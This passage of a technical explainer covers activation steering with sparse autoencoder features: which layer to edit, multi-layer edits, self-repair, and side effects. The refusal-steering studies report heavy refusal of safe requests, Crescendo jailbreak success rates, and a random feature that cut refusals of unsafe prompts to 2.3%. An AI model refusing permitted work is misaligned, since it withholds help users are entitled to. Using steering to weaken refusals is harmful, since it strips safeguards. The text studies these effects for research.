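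Raj first tests every layer at strengths of −1 and 1, finds the layer with the largest difference between the two, and tests the nine layers centred on it at eight strengths from −2 to 2. Raj chooses the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions, then the strength that changes the behaviour most without reducing performance on three general tests by more than a fixed amount. The layer and strength then stay the same, even if the final test goes badly.

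For a model with 32 layers, the search covers about 118 combinations of layer and strength. Each combination uses 68 to 300 validation questions, depending on the behaviour. Raj compares the probabilities of the two answer options, which takes much less compute than generating and grading text.

The effects carried over well to new questions. Across 109 settings, the average change in the probability of the intended answer was 12.5 percentage points on the validation questions and 12.4 on the test questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two. Preserving other abilities was harder. When the allowed loss in other abilities was three percentage points, 48 of 55 settings still had a clear effect on the behaviour, but only 40 of those also stayed within the limit on new ability tests.

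Results on two-option questions did not always carry over to open-ended writing. Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but steering hallucination in either direction raised its average rating from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. A layer selected by a scan can therefore be reliable for the test used in the scan but a poor choice for the task the researcher cares about.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

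*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the intuitive approach of finding the layer that stores some information and editing it there. The study used 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. Unlike steering, its edits permanently changed the model's weights.

To locate a fact such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, they used a method called causal tracing:

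1. Add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right answer.
2. Run the model again and restore the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers.
3. Measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Layers where the probability recovers most appear to hold the information. The researchers then used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer. If *p* is the probability of the false answer before the edit and *p*′ the probability afterwards, the edit's success is

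$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

Tracing did not predict where an edit would work. The correlation between tracing and success was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked well at layer 6 even for facts that tracing located around layers 16 to 20.

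Average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the last layer. The 94.7% therefore doesn't show that the layer needed careful tuning. The high success rates also left little room for tracing to improve the choice of layer, but Hase and colleagues found no useful relationship between tracing results and editing success with other editing methods, models and measures of success either.

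They also tried a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to recover the correct answer from the noisy input. On this task, tracing results were related to editing success, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

One likely reason is that an edit doesn't have to replace information where the model stores it. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large enough change at another layer can outweigh the original information.

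Later steering results also show that a layer where information is easy to detect can be a poor place to change behaviour. In AxBench, the ReFT-r1 vectors for Gemma 2 2B detected concepts slightly better at 81% depth than at 42%, ranking a text with the concept above one without it 96.5% of the time instead of 95.2%, but their steering score was lower at the later layer (0.509 instead of 0.633). SAE features in the 9B model also detected concepts slightly better at the later layer but steered worse in the original test. In Llama 3.1 8B, languages became more distinct towards the end, but switching between them worked best near the middle. Claude kept writing in Spanish even when "Spanish" was replaced with "French" where the Jacobian lens could read it.

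The alignment method of Robertson and colleagues is a partial exception, because it uses activations to predict where steering will work. But it measures how consistently examples point in the same direction, not how much information a layer contains. The method sometimes fails, so consistency isn't enough to predict where steering will work either.

### A procedure for choosing a layer

No current method can replace testing, so the practical aim is to test fewer layers. For SAE features, the following order combines the cheapest useful steps:

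1. Write test prompts that resemble the intended use, and set some aside for the final test. If the aim is to change open-ended writing, don't choose the layer from two-option questions alone.
2. List the layers that have a dictionary for the model. Start with three or four between about 35% and 70% depth, and add one near 75%, where SAE features have sometimes done better. For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope leaves only layers 20 and 31 to compare, since layer 9 is much earlier.
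3. If there are many candidate layers, rank them by alignment on contrasting prompts. For a change of language, use the balance rule instead. Keep at least one middle layer that the ranking does not favour, because neither method has a proven record with single features.
4. Choose several features separately at each layer. Don't reject a middle-layer feature only because the logit lens gives it an unhelpful word list.
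5. Test every candidate at several strengths and compare the layers at their best settings. Using the same strength everywhere could favour one layer by accident.
6. If the best layer is at the edge of the range, test beyond it. Otherwise, test its neighbours if they have dictionaries.
7. Fix the layer, feature and strength, then run the prompts that were set aside, along with tests of abilities that should stay the same. If the edit fails, use new test prompts for the next attempt.

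## What does an edit at one layer miss?

Editing one layer may not be enough, although methods for choosing a layer assume that it is. The model may build up a concept over several layers, so that any one layer's dictionary holds only part of it. Later layers may add the old content back or counteract the edit. The direction that represents a concept may also change from layer to layer, so a vector found at one layer may not work at another.

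Several groups have built dictionaries or edits that span layers. Few have compared these with a good edit at one layer, and in those comparisons the single-layer edit often did about as well.

### Concepts built up over several layers

Training rewards a model for its final prediction, not for keeping each computation in one layer. Templeton and colleagues therefore believe that many features in large models are spread over several layers, which is called cross-layer superposition.

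*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the structure of the residual stream makes it easy for a model to split one step of a computation between two neighbouring blocks. The blocks work almost like parallel branches, because both read nearly the same vector and both add to it. A model can split a step this way if it has more layers than the computation has steps.

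Suppose four successive layers add 4, 3, 2 and 1 units of "sarcasm" to the residual stream. A dictionary trained after the second layer captures 7 units. Clamping its sarcasm feature to zero removes those 7, but the next two layers may still add their 3. A dictionary trained after the fourth layer captures all 10, but fewer layers remain to process the edited stream. The problem is worse for removing a concept than for adding one, because a stronger edit can make up for the missing units when adding.

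Training on the residual stream therefore solves only part of the problem. Templeton and colleagues think a dictionary trained on one layer can never properly interpret features that later layers partly represent.

There is little direct evidence of how often several layers build a feature together. When Lindsey and colleagues trained one dictionary on all the layers of an 18-layer model, most features were strongest at one layer and weakened on either side, often gradually. This pattern is consistent with several layers building a feature together, but also with one layer creating it and the next amplifying it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also distinguishes features built jointly across layers from those that only persist across them. A feature that one layer writes and ten later layers carry along appears in many dictionaries, and each dictionary can contain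 the whole feature.

### Later layers can compensate

In the codebook experiments, swapping a state's code in one MLP layer did much less than swapping it in all of them, a small example of later layers restoring old content. Later layers in larger models can also silently compensate when a researcher removes an earlier layer's contribution. McGrath and colleagues named this self-repair the Hydra effect in 2023, and McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*.

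Self-repair makes failed suppression hard to interpret. If clamping a feature to zero leaves the answer unchanged, the feature may be irrelevant, or the model may normally use it but compensate through other components when it is removed.

McKenzie and colleagues studied a more visible kind of recovery, in which a model explicitly starts its answer again. They asked five chat models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and amplified a randomly chosen SAE feature unrelated to the question at every token of the answer. They set the strength separately for each feature so that first attempts would average about 30 out of 100 for relevance. A judge model then identified any restarts and scored each attempt.

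In one case, McKenzie and colleagues amplified a feature for body positions while Llama 3.3 70B answered the probability question. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. Its score rose from 0 on the first attempt to 75 on the second, although the second also brought in Snell's law from optics. The researchers call such recoveries endogenous steering resistance.

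Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and the last attempt was better than the first in 3.8%. The other four models, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Gemma 2, recovered in under 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 answers.

McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of model size on resistance to steering from the effects of architecture and training. The 70B model also had 47 layers left after the edit in which to respond, while the others had between 10 and 24.

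For the 70B result, the dictionary came from layer 50 of 80, but McKenzie and colleagues added its decoder directions at layer 33 because this gave better answers and clearer recoveries. They acknowledge that choosing the layer by its results could bias the study. Changing layers also makes the labels less reliable, since a direction that means "body positions" at layer 50 could mean something else at layer 33.

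A control suggests that the mismatch did not cause the recoveries. McKenzie and colleagues made other steering vectors from the model's activations on random Wikipedia articles, taken at the same layer they steered. With these vectors, the model still recovered in 3.6% of 278 answers (95% confidence interval 2.0% to 6.5%).

### What drives the recovery

To find features involved in recovery, McKenzie and colleagues compared answers paired with their own questions to answers paired with the wrong questions, which gave 26 features. Clamping all of them to zero lowered the rate of new attempts from 7.4% to 5.5% and the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%. Clamping random features with similar activity gave a recovery rate of 4.2%, within the margin of error of the original rate. On 20 new questions, the model recovered in 5.0% of answers, and removing the 26 features cut this by 30%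 to 45%.

These features contribute to recovery, but most recoveries happened without them. About half of the features were more active when the answer was on topic, and removing either half reduced recovery, so they are not simply detectors of off-topic text.

Later layers don't need to detect the edit for a recovery to begin, because reading its own off-topic text is enough to make the model start again. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy of the model, it started again in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases. The edit hinders recovery, since the steered model started again in only 2% to 3% of answers to the same questions. Its new attempts were better about 50% of the time, compared with about 95% for the unsteered copy.

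Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain, because the edit is still pushing the model away from the topic. In another test, steered continuations scored 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction of the same length. On-topic text in the context accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from internal resistance, or the correction may be more useful context than an ordinary passage.

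For someone steering a model, a 3.8% recovery rate is low, although the count leaves out silent recoveries. The rate rose to 14.8% when McKenzie and colleagues told the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. They did not test whether models resist edits at several layers or edits intended to make them safer.

### Features that change between layers

An SAE numbers its features independently of the SAE at the next layer, so finding the same feature again requires a matching method. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, match features by their decoder directions. With all directions scaled to length one, the best match for a feature with direction $d$ is the feature *k* in the other dictionary that maximises

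$$d \cdot d'_k$$

One method compares each residual-stream feature with the features of the previous layer's stream and of the attention and MLP outputs in between. If only the earlier stream has a close match, the model probably carried the feature over. If the earlier stream and a block's output both have a match, the block probably processed the feature. If only a block's output has a match, the feature is probably new. Some features match nothing, and similarity can't explain where they came from.

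In Gemma 2 2B, many features in the first six layers had no clear origin. The pattern of origins was fairly stable in the middle layers. After layer 18, at about 73% depth, fewer new features appeared and most features came from the previous layer. A match in the late layers is therefore more likely to be the same feature than a match near the middle, where many new features still appear.

Laptev and colleagues also tested whether removing a feature's predecessor switched the feature off. Removing the closest match did so much more often than removing a random one of the five closest, so the similarity between directions helps to find causal links.

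Matches become less reliable as the layers get further apart. Suppose a feature's direction turns by 26 degrees at each layer, always the same way. Its cosine similarity to the original direction is 0.90 after one layer but only about 0.2 after three. Laptev and colleagues therefore match neighbouring layers and chain the matches.

Lindsey and colleagues found that most feature directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but still drifted substantially, even where the feature remained strong. MLP blocks seem to pass on many features with the same meaning but in a different direction.

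This matters more when a vector is added at a different layer from the one where it was found. A vector added at its original layer passes through later blocks, which may convert it, along with the rest of the activation, into the form that later layers use. Adding the same vector ten layers later skips any conversion by the blocks in between.

### Dictionaries that cover several layers

A crosscoder is a dictionary whose features can read from and write to many layers. Write $x^\ell$ for the residual-stream vector at layer $\ell$. The encoder adds up evidence from all the layers:

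$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_\ell W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

The decoder then reconstructs each layer from the same list of activations:

$$\hat{x}^\ell = W^\ell_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^\ell_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature therefore has a single activation but a separate decoder direction $d_i^\ell$ at every layer, so its direction can drift. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert x^\ell - \hat{x}^\ell \rVert^2 + \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert$$

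A crosscoder's sparsity penalty on each feature scales with the total length of that feature's directions across layers. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a model that combines two features into a third and keeps all three in the residual stream. Separate SAEs would contain 13 features in total across the layers involved, while an ideal crosscoder would contain three. In their 18-layer model, however, a crosscoder trained with a large compute budget needed about twice as much compute as separate SAEs to reach the same loss.

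Steering with a crosscoder feature by adding $\alpha d_i^\ell$ at every layer would overshoot, because the direction at a layer describes all of the feature that the stream contains there, including what earlier layers passed on. If the direction is the same at five layers, adding it at each leaves five times the intended amount after the fifth. To hold the feature at a steady strength, one would add the full direction once and then only the change from layer to layer, $\alpha(d_i^\ell - d_i^{\ell-1})$. This still assumes that later blocks don't amplify or cancel the edit.

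Crosscoder features may also span fewer layers than they seem to. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, removed one layer at a time from a crosscoder's input and measured the average relative change $S^\ell$ in each feature's activation. They summarise the result as

$$c = \frac{\sum_\ell S^\ell}{\max_\ell S^\ell}$$

With eight layers, *c* ranges from 1, when only one layer matters, to 8, when all matter equally. It averaged about 2. The same ratio calculated from the lengths of the decoder directions was above 7, so those lengths make features look far more spread out across layers than they are.

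Demou and colleagues' remedy makes the layers share parameters and hides random layers from the encoder during training. On six classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the average F1 score was 51.2 for an ordinary crosscoder, 64.8 for separate SAEs and 73.0 for the new version. It was 81.9 when the layers shared parameters but none were hidden. However, in Pythia 410M, where they compared how widely each version's features spread across layers, the spread measure *c* roughly doubled only with both changes. The version that classified best was therefore probably not the one whose features depended on the most layers.

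Those tests measure detection rather than control. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) did intervene on crosscoder features. It found features in a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model that make the word "wait" more or less likely, and changing them led to behaviour such as starting again or double-checking. But these crosscoders compared the reasoning model with its base version, so this result is not evidence that linking layers improves steering.

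A simpler design trains one ordinary SAE on the vectors from every layer, treating each vector as a separate example. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) found that a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, though they had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. That layer differed between tokens, so a fixed steering layer would be wrong for some tokens. Features were active at more layers in larger models, where neighbouring layers are also more alike.

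A shared dictionary's reconstructions are not always accurate enough to replace the original activations. Replacing the activations at a layer with their reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.40 to 0.57 in five Pythia models and by 1.48 in Gemma 2 2B.

### Steering matched features together

Laptev and colleagues also used their matches for steering, turning related features up or down at several layers of Gemma 2 2B. They report that this gave targeted control over the theme of the generated text, and describe it as the first multi-layer steering with SAE features.

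*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar idea against eight other methods. It links features in successive dictionaries if both are active on the same text and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10. It then keeps the 30 links most specific to the behaviour, averages the linked directions at each layer, and adds these averages with the same strength at every layer. The similarity threshold is lenient, since 0.10 is an angle of 84 degrees.

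The method was meant to reduce toxicity, anger and sycophancy. Across eight combinations of model and test, it was the only one that always had a measurable effect while keeping perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, within set limits. It had the largest effect in three of the eight.

The method was also tried at a single middle layer. The table shows how much each version reduced the behaviour, with the ratio of steered to unsteered perplexity in brackets. A ratio of 1 means no change in perplexity, and a ratio near zero suggests repetitive text.

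| Model and behaviour | Several layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, sycophancy | 0.054 (1.04) | outside the perplexity limits |
| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | 0.075 (1.06) | 0.057 (0.94) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 0.128 (1.49) | 0.193 (1.04) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, toxicity | 0.090 (0.12) | 0.090 (0.12) |

Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that steering at several layers is necessary. Their results support this for sycophancy in Gemma, where the effect was small. For sycophancy in Llama, steering at one layer had a larger effect and changed perplexity less than steering at several. For toxicity in Llama, the two methods gave identical results, and the low perplexity suggests that both made the text repetitive.

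Adding layers did not help by itself. Applying difference-in-means vectors at the same layers as the paper's own edits did not reduce the behaviour further, and it made the text incoherent at most steering strengths. A multi-layer edit therefore seems to need directions that work together.

### Choosing several layers for each prompt

The best set of layers may also vary from prompt to prompt. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) tested this in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, using yes-or-no questions about six personality traits. They steered Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B with difference-in-means vectors, not SAE features.

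Llama and Aya each have 32 layers, and thus 4,960 possible sets of three. For every question, the researchers found the set where editing most raised the probability of the answer showing the trait. They then trained a small network to rank the layers from the prompt alone. On questions where the probability of that answer was not already close to 1, the layers the network chose gave 93% of the best possible gain in Llama and 66% in Aya.

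Nelwan and Wicaksono got most of this benefit without making a separate choice for every prompt. They prepared two fixed sets, one for questions where "yes" shows the trait and one for questions where "no" does, and used a classifier to pick between them. When both methods could also adjust the number of layers, the fixed sets did at least as well as choosing separately for each prompt in 19 of 24 comparisons.

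Editing the same set of layers for every question could do harm. For one trait in Llama, the unsteered probability of the intended answer was 81.7%. Editing the layer with the best average effect raised it to 89.2%. Adding the next-best layer gave 88.7%, and adding a third lowered it to 73.6%, below the unsteered level. Choosing layers separately for each question, with the intended answers known, gave 91.1% with one layer, 96.0% with two and 97.6% with three.

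With the trained network, editing three layers instead of one raised the average probability by about 7 percentage points in Llama and by between 1 and 2 in Aya. But each layer received a full-strength vector, so the three-layer edit was much stronger. The vectors in the useful middle layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in Llama, and three equally long vectors that similar add up to one about 2.6 times as long. Nelwan and Wicaksono also found that editing two layers together had almost no effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. One layer at a higher strength might therefore achieve much of the gain, but they did not vary the strength at a single layer.

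### Small edits in many layers

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) spread an edit over individual numbers in the outputs of attention heads, which they call neurons. They measure how each neuron's average activation differs between prompts where the model does a task and prompts where it doesn't, then use a gradient to estimate the effect of that change, much as Guo and colleagues did for SAE features. They start with the neurons that have the largest estimated effects and repeatedly adjust which ones to edit and how strongly. The adjustment matters because the neurons interact. Some neurons expected to raise the score of the correct answer lowered it, and the best strength for one depended on the strength of another in a different layer.

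The tasks, given without examples in the prompt, included naming a country's capital and picking the fruit from a list of words. With 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of those available, average accuracy was 86% to 98%, depending on the model and type of task. Without the repeated adjustment, it was 53% to 74%. Function vectors, which change the whole residual stream at one layer, reached 33% to 63% even at the best layer for each task.

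The advantage over function vectors in that comparison may come mostly from optimising the edit rather than from editing many layers. Ernst and colleagues also restricted their method to one layer, a third of the way through the model. One layer was enough when the method used 64 or more neurons, although spreading them across layers worked much better when there were very few.

The method also worked on AxBench, where it performed about as well as recent trained steering vectors when it could edit as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. These edits are harder to interpret than their small size suggests. Across 150 concepts that Gemma 2 9B expressed well after an edit to 256 neurons, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the edits. These neurons probably help express concepts in general, so finding one in an edit reveals little about the concept.

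### The costs of editing more layers

Every extra layer adds a strength to choose. Trying eight strengths at one layer takes eight tests, while trying every combination at four layers takes 4,096. Saadatinia and colleagues avoid this search by using one strength for all layers, and Nelwan and Wicaksono fix the strengths in advance. Both shortcuts could miss a better combination. Ernst and colleagues optimise the strengths, which takes more computation and requires examples of the desired output.

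Edits at multiple layers also compound, because an early edit changes what every later layer receives. Clamping should limit this better than adding fixed vectors. If an early edit has already raised a matching feature at a later layer, clamping that feature adds only what is needed to reach the target value. This works only if the early edit activates the matching feature in the later layer's dictionary.

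Editing several layers also makes it harder to tell which edit caused a change, because testing them all together doesn't separate their effects. Four edits can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and each layer's features need their own checks, since features with matching directions may have different effects.

Editing one layer has been enough for a wide range of changes, including all the steering examples from Claude 3 Sonnet. In one of these, turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias made the model complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" and explain that most nurses have historically been women. Trained vectors at one layer have also come fairly close to the performance of prompting on AxBench.

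Most of these edits add something to the output. Other layers are most likely to matter when an edit removes a concept, because they can supply what was removed. It therefore makes sense to start by editing one layer at several strengths. If turning a feature up clearly affects the output but suppressing it changes little, the next step is to look for matching features in later layers and suppress those too.

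## What else changes when a feature is turned up?

Turning up a single feature slightly hardly changes the output. In a useful middle range, the text reflects the feature's meaning but stays fluent and relevant. Beyond that range, the model repeats itself, ignores the request or writes nonsense. Even when the text still reads well, the model may answer fewer exam questions correctly, or change its answers on topics that the feature's label does not mention.

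### From no effect to nonsense

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives this pattern mathematically for a simplified model and tests it on eleven language models. The paper studies difference-in-means vectors and leaves SAE features for future work, but steering adds both kinds of vector to the stream in the same way.

In the simplified model, adding $\alpha$ times a vector changes each word's score in proportion to $\alpha$ and to how well the word fits the vector. Suppose the vector represents joy, "happy" fits it with a value of 1, "ecstatic" with 2 and "table" with 0. If these are the only possible next words, their probabilities change as follows:

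| Strength | "table" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 53% | 44% | 3% |
| 4 | 10% | 58% | 32% |
| 8 | 0% | 3% | 97% |

As the steering strength increases, "happy" becomes more likely at first, then less likely as the word that fits the vector best replaces it. At strength 8, the model writes almost nothing but "ecstatic". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most words peak in this way, and that words unrelated to the concept peak at lower strengths than related ones. Between these peaks, the concept is becoming more likely but no single word dominates. The peaks depend on the preceding text, so a good strength for one prompt can be too high for another.

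They also calculate how much steering worsens the model's predictions overall. For small strengths, the prediction loss rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2 \sum_j \pi_j \operatorname{Var}_j(M)$$

Here $\pi_j$ is how often context *j* occurs, and $\operatorname{Var}_j(M)$ measures how much the vector's effect varies across possible next words. Halving the strength therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter. The derivation assumes that the unsteered model predicts its training data perfectly, so any change makes it worse. Real models don't, but the loss still had a U-shape around zero strength in the models tested.

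Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing a steering strength by finding the point where the output clearly degenerates, then searching only below it, with a limit on how much the loss may rise.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that under strong steering, some small models became repetitive and others became incoherent. Qwen2.5 started mixing in Chinese. The repetitive text had low perplexity, so low perplexity does not show that an edit is safe. *Mind the coherence gap* also found coherence to be a major difficulty when it compared Goodfire's automatic steering with prompting.

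### Why strong edits do damage

A transformer block rescales the residual stream's vector to a standard size before using it, so adding a long vector shrinks the original content. Suppose the original vector has length 10 and an edit adds a vector at right angles to it. After rescaling, the original content keeps 89% of its former strength if the added vector has length 5, 71% if it has length 10, and 20% if it has length 50. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the strength keeps growing, the output eventually depends only on the added vector, not on the prompt.

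The same strength can be weak in one model and overwhelming in another. At the layers that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen edited, the stream's average length over the prompt was about 1,577 in Qwen3 1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a vector of length 100 would be a small change in Qwen, but in Llama it would be nearly three times the stream's average length. In Qwen, the average length over generated tokens was about 840, so a fixed addition disturbs the answer more than the prompt.

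Decoder directions also overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of *c*, adding $\alpha$ units of one also adds $\alpha c$ units along the other. Khan and colleagues found that refusal-related features at the middle of Gemma 2 9B had an average similarity of 0.40 to their nearest neighbour and 0.21 to their 50 nearest. Turning up such a feature by 100 units would therefore move the residual stream about 40 units along its nearest neighbour's direction. Later layers are probably robust to small false signals of this kind, but not to large ones.

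The damage depends on more than size and overlap, because later layers respond more to some directions than to others. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned up three features together in Gemma 2 2B, 58.3% of its answers to unrelated requests, such as a soup recipe, broke down. With random directions of the same total length, 1.7% did.

### Social bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured side effects for 29 features from the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Most concerned social bias or politics. The researchers, led by Esin Durmus, tested general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and PubMedQA, which has questions about biomedical research. They measured nine kinds of social bias with the BBQ benchmark, and political views with questions about abortion and immigration.

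Durmus and colleagues (2024) varied the steering factor from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU changed little between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. If the factor has the same units as in the earlier Sonnet experiments, the Golden Gate Bridge example, which used a factor of 10, was well outside that range too. The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* includes a reply produced with a feature for awareness of gender bias turned up to 12. Asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the model instead greeted the user and discussed the history of women in elementary teaching.

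Even within the safe range, features affected topics outside their labels. Raising the gender feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points and the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A feature about immigrants taking jobs changed the immigration answers by only 3.9 points.

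The link between abortion and immigration may not come from the dictionary, because prompts had a similar effect. The model chose anti-immigration answers 51.5% of the time when prompted to generally oppose abortion, and 16.3% of the time when prompted to generally support abortion rights. These opinions often go together in public debate, and the model may have learned that association. The pattern was uneven, though, since a prompt *strongly* supporting abortion rights gave 40.9%.

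Turning up the "multiple perspectives" or "neutrality and impartiality" feature tended to lower all nine kinds of bias. At a factor of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without lowering accuracy on BBQ, while the neutrality feature lowered it slightly. A feature for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. Anthropic interprets 50% as neutral, but a model choosing at random between two answers would also score 50%.

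All these tests were multiple-choice, and the researchers sampled only ten answers per question, so the smaller changes are uncertain. They also steered the model while it read the question, which may have changed how it understood the question as well as how it answered.

### Refusal features in Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse dangerous requests more often. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features after the model's sixth layer, where the training loss was much lower than elsewhere. They recorded which features were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They then clamped each of these candidates to an activation of 12 and chose the one that increased refusals most consistently.

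The table compares steering with this feature at two strengths against using a system prompt that asks the model to consider safety. WildGuard contains unsafe requests and safe ones that look suspicious. Crescendo is an attack that leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns. TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school maths problems.

| Measure | Unsteered | System prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
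|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused, WildGuard | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused, WildGuard | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Successful Crescendo attacks | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Clamping the feature to 10 raised the refusal rate by 32 percentage points on unsafe requests and 35 on safe ones, so the model refused more often without getting better at distinguishing between them.

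Refusals do not explain the lower exam scores, because O'Brien and colleagues found none in the benchmark answers. Accuracy fell even in harmless subjects such as mathematics. On MMLU, the steered model developed a strong preference for option C. Reconstruction error is not the cause either, because they added it back after each edit.

Turning up a philosophy feature could harm the benchmark scores even more, so the problem was not specific to refusal. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B, turning up a refusal feature raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard requests from 59.8% to 80.0% but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.9% to 60.7%.

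A company could limit the damage by steering only when a separate classifier flags a request as possibly unsafe. O'Brien and colleagues recommend this for borderline cases, though the model would still be impaired whenever the classifier flagged a safe request.

### Newer models and dictionaries

The bias and refusal studies are from 2024, and Phi-3 Mini's dictionary was small and came from an early layer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries directly on chat versions of Qwen3 and steered one refusal feature in each of two models, at layers 18 and 19. The table shows refusal rates on XSTest, whose safe prompts include alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process.

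| Model | Unsafe, unsteered | Unsafe, steered | Safe, unsteered | Safe, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.5% | 76.0% | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 68.5% | 95.0% | 3.2% | 51.6% |

He et al. wanted the model to refuse everything, so by their standard the extra refusals of safe prompts were a success. For a product, the 4B result would be as impractical as the Phi-3 Mini result. The smaller model had a much better trade-off, with refusals rising 16.5 points on unsafe prompts and about 5 points on safe ones.

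Steering the 4B model with a random feature reduced its refusals of unsafe prompts to 2.3%. The test counted any answer without phrases such as "I'm sorry" as compliance, even nonsense, so the model did not necessarily give dangerous answers. The case study measured refusals but not general ability, so it can't show whether the newer dictionaries avoid the losses on exams.

Large changes in content do not always make the writing worse. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned up a feature for AI capabilities in Llama 3.1 8B, and AI vocabulary appeared in 50% to 80% of answers about soup, car engines and flat tyres. This off-topic content is itself a side effect, but the answers' wording was as varied as before, and 83.3% of the texts passed a strict test for repetition. The feature's dictionary, like He and colleagues' dictionaries for Qwen3, came from a chat model.

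Limiting where an edit applies can reduce its side effects. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) steers only the last token of the prompt and reports small side effects on MMLU and GSM8K. The choice of vector also matters. When the researchers steered every token, the best competing methods produced fragments of web addresses on MMLU, while their own method kept most of its accuracy.

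### Designing a vector around its side effects

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, use a dictionary to measure what steering does to the text instead of taking the steering vector directly from it. Their method, SAE-targeted steering, measures the effects of a vector in three steps:

1. Add the vector at one layer, which was layer 12 in Gemma 2 2B, and generate many short texts.
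2. Feed the finished texts back through the model and record the average activation of every SAE feature at that same layer.
3. Subtract the averages for texts from the unsteered model.

The result shows which features the steered *text* activates, not how the edit spreads through later layers during generation. For example, one feature responds to the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it mainly activated features for the digits of years, because a year often comes next.

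Chalnev and colleagues measured 50,000 vectors in this way and fitted a linear model that predicts the changes *y* from a vector *x*:

$$\hat{y} = xM + b$$

Column *j* of *M*, written $M_j$, is the direction that raises feature *j* most for its length. The term *b* contains changes that tend to occur whatever the vector. To target feature *j*, they use

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}$$

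and scale the result to length one. The subtraction is meant to counteract the common changes.

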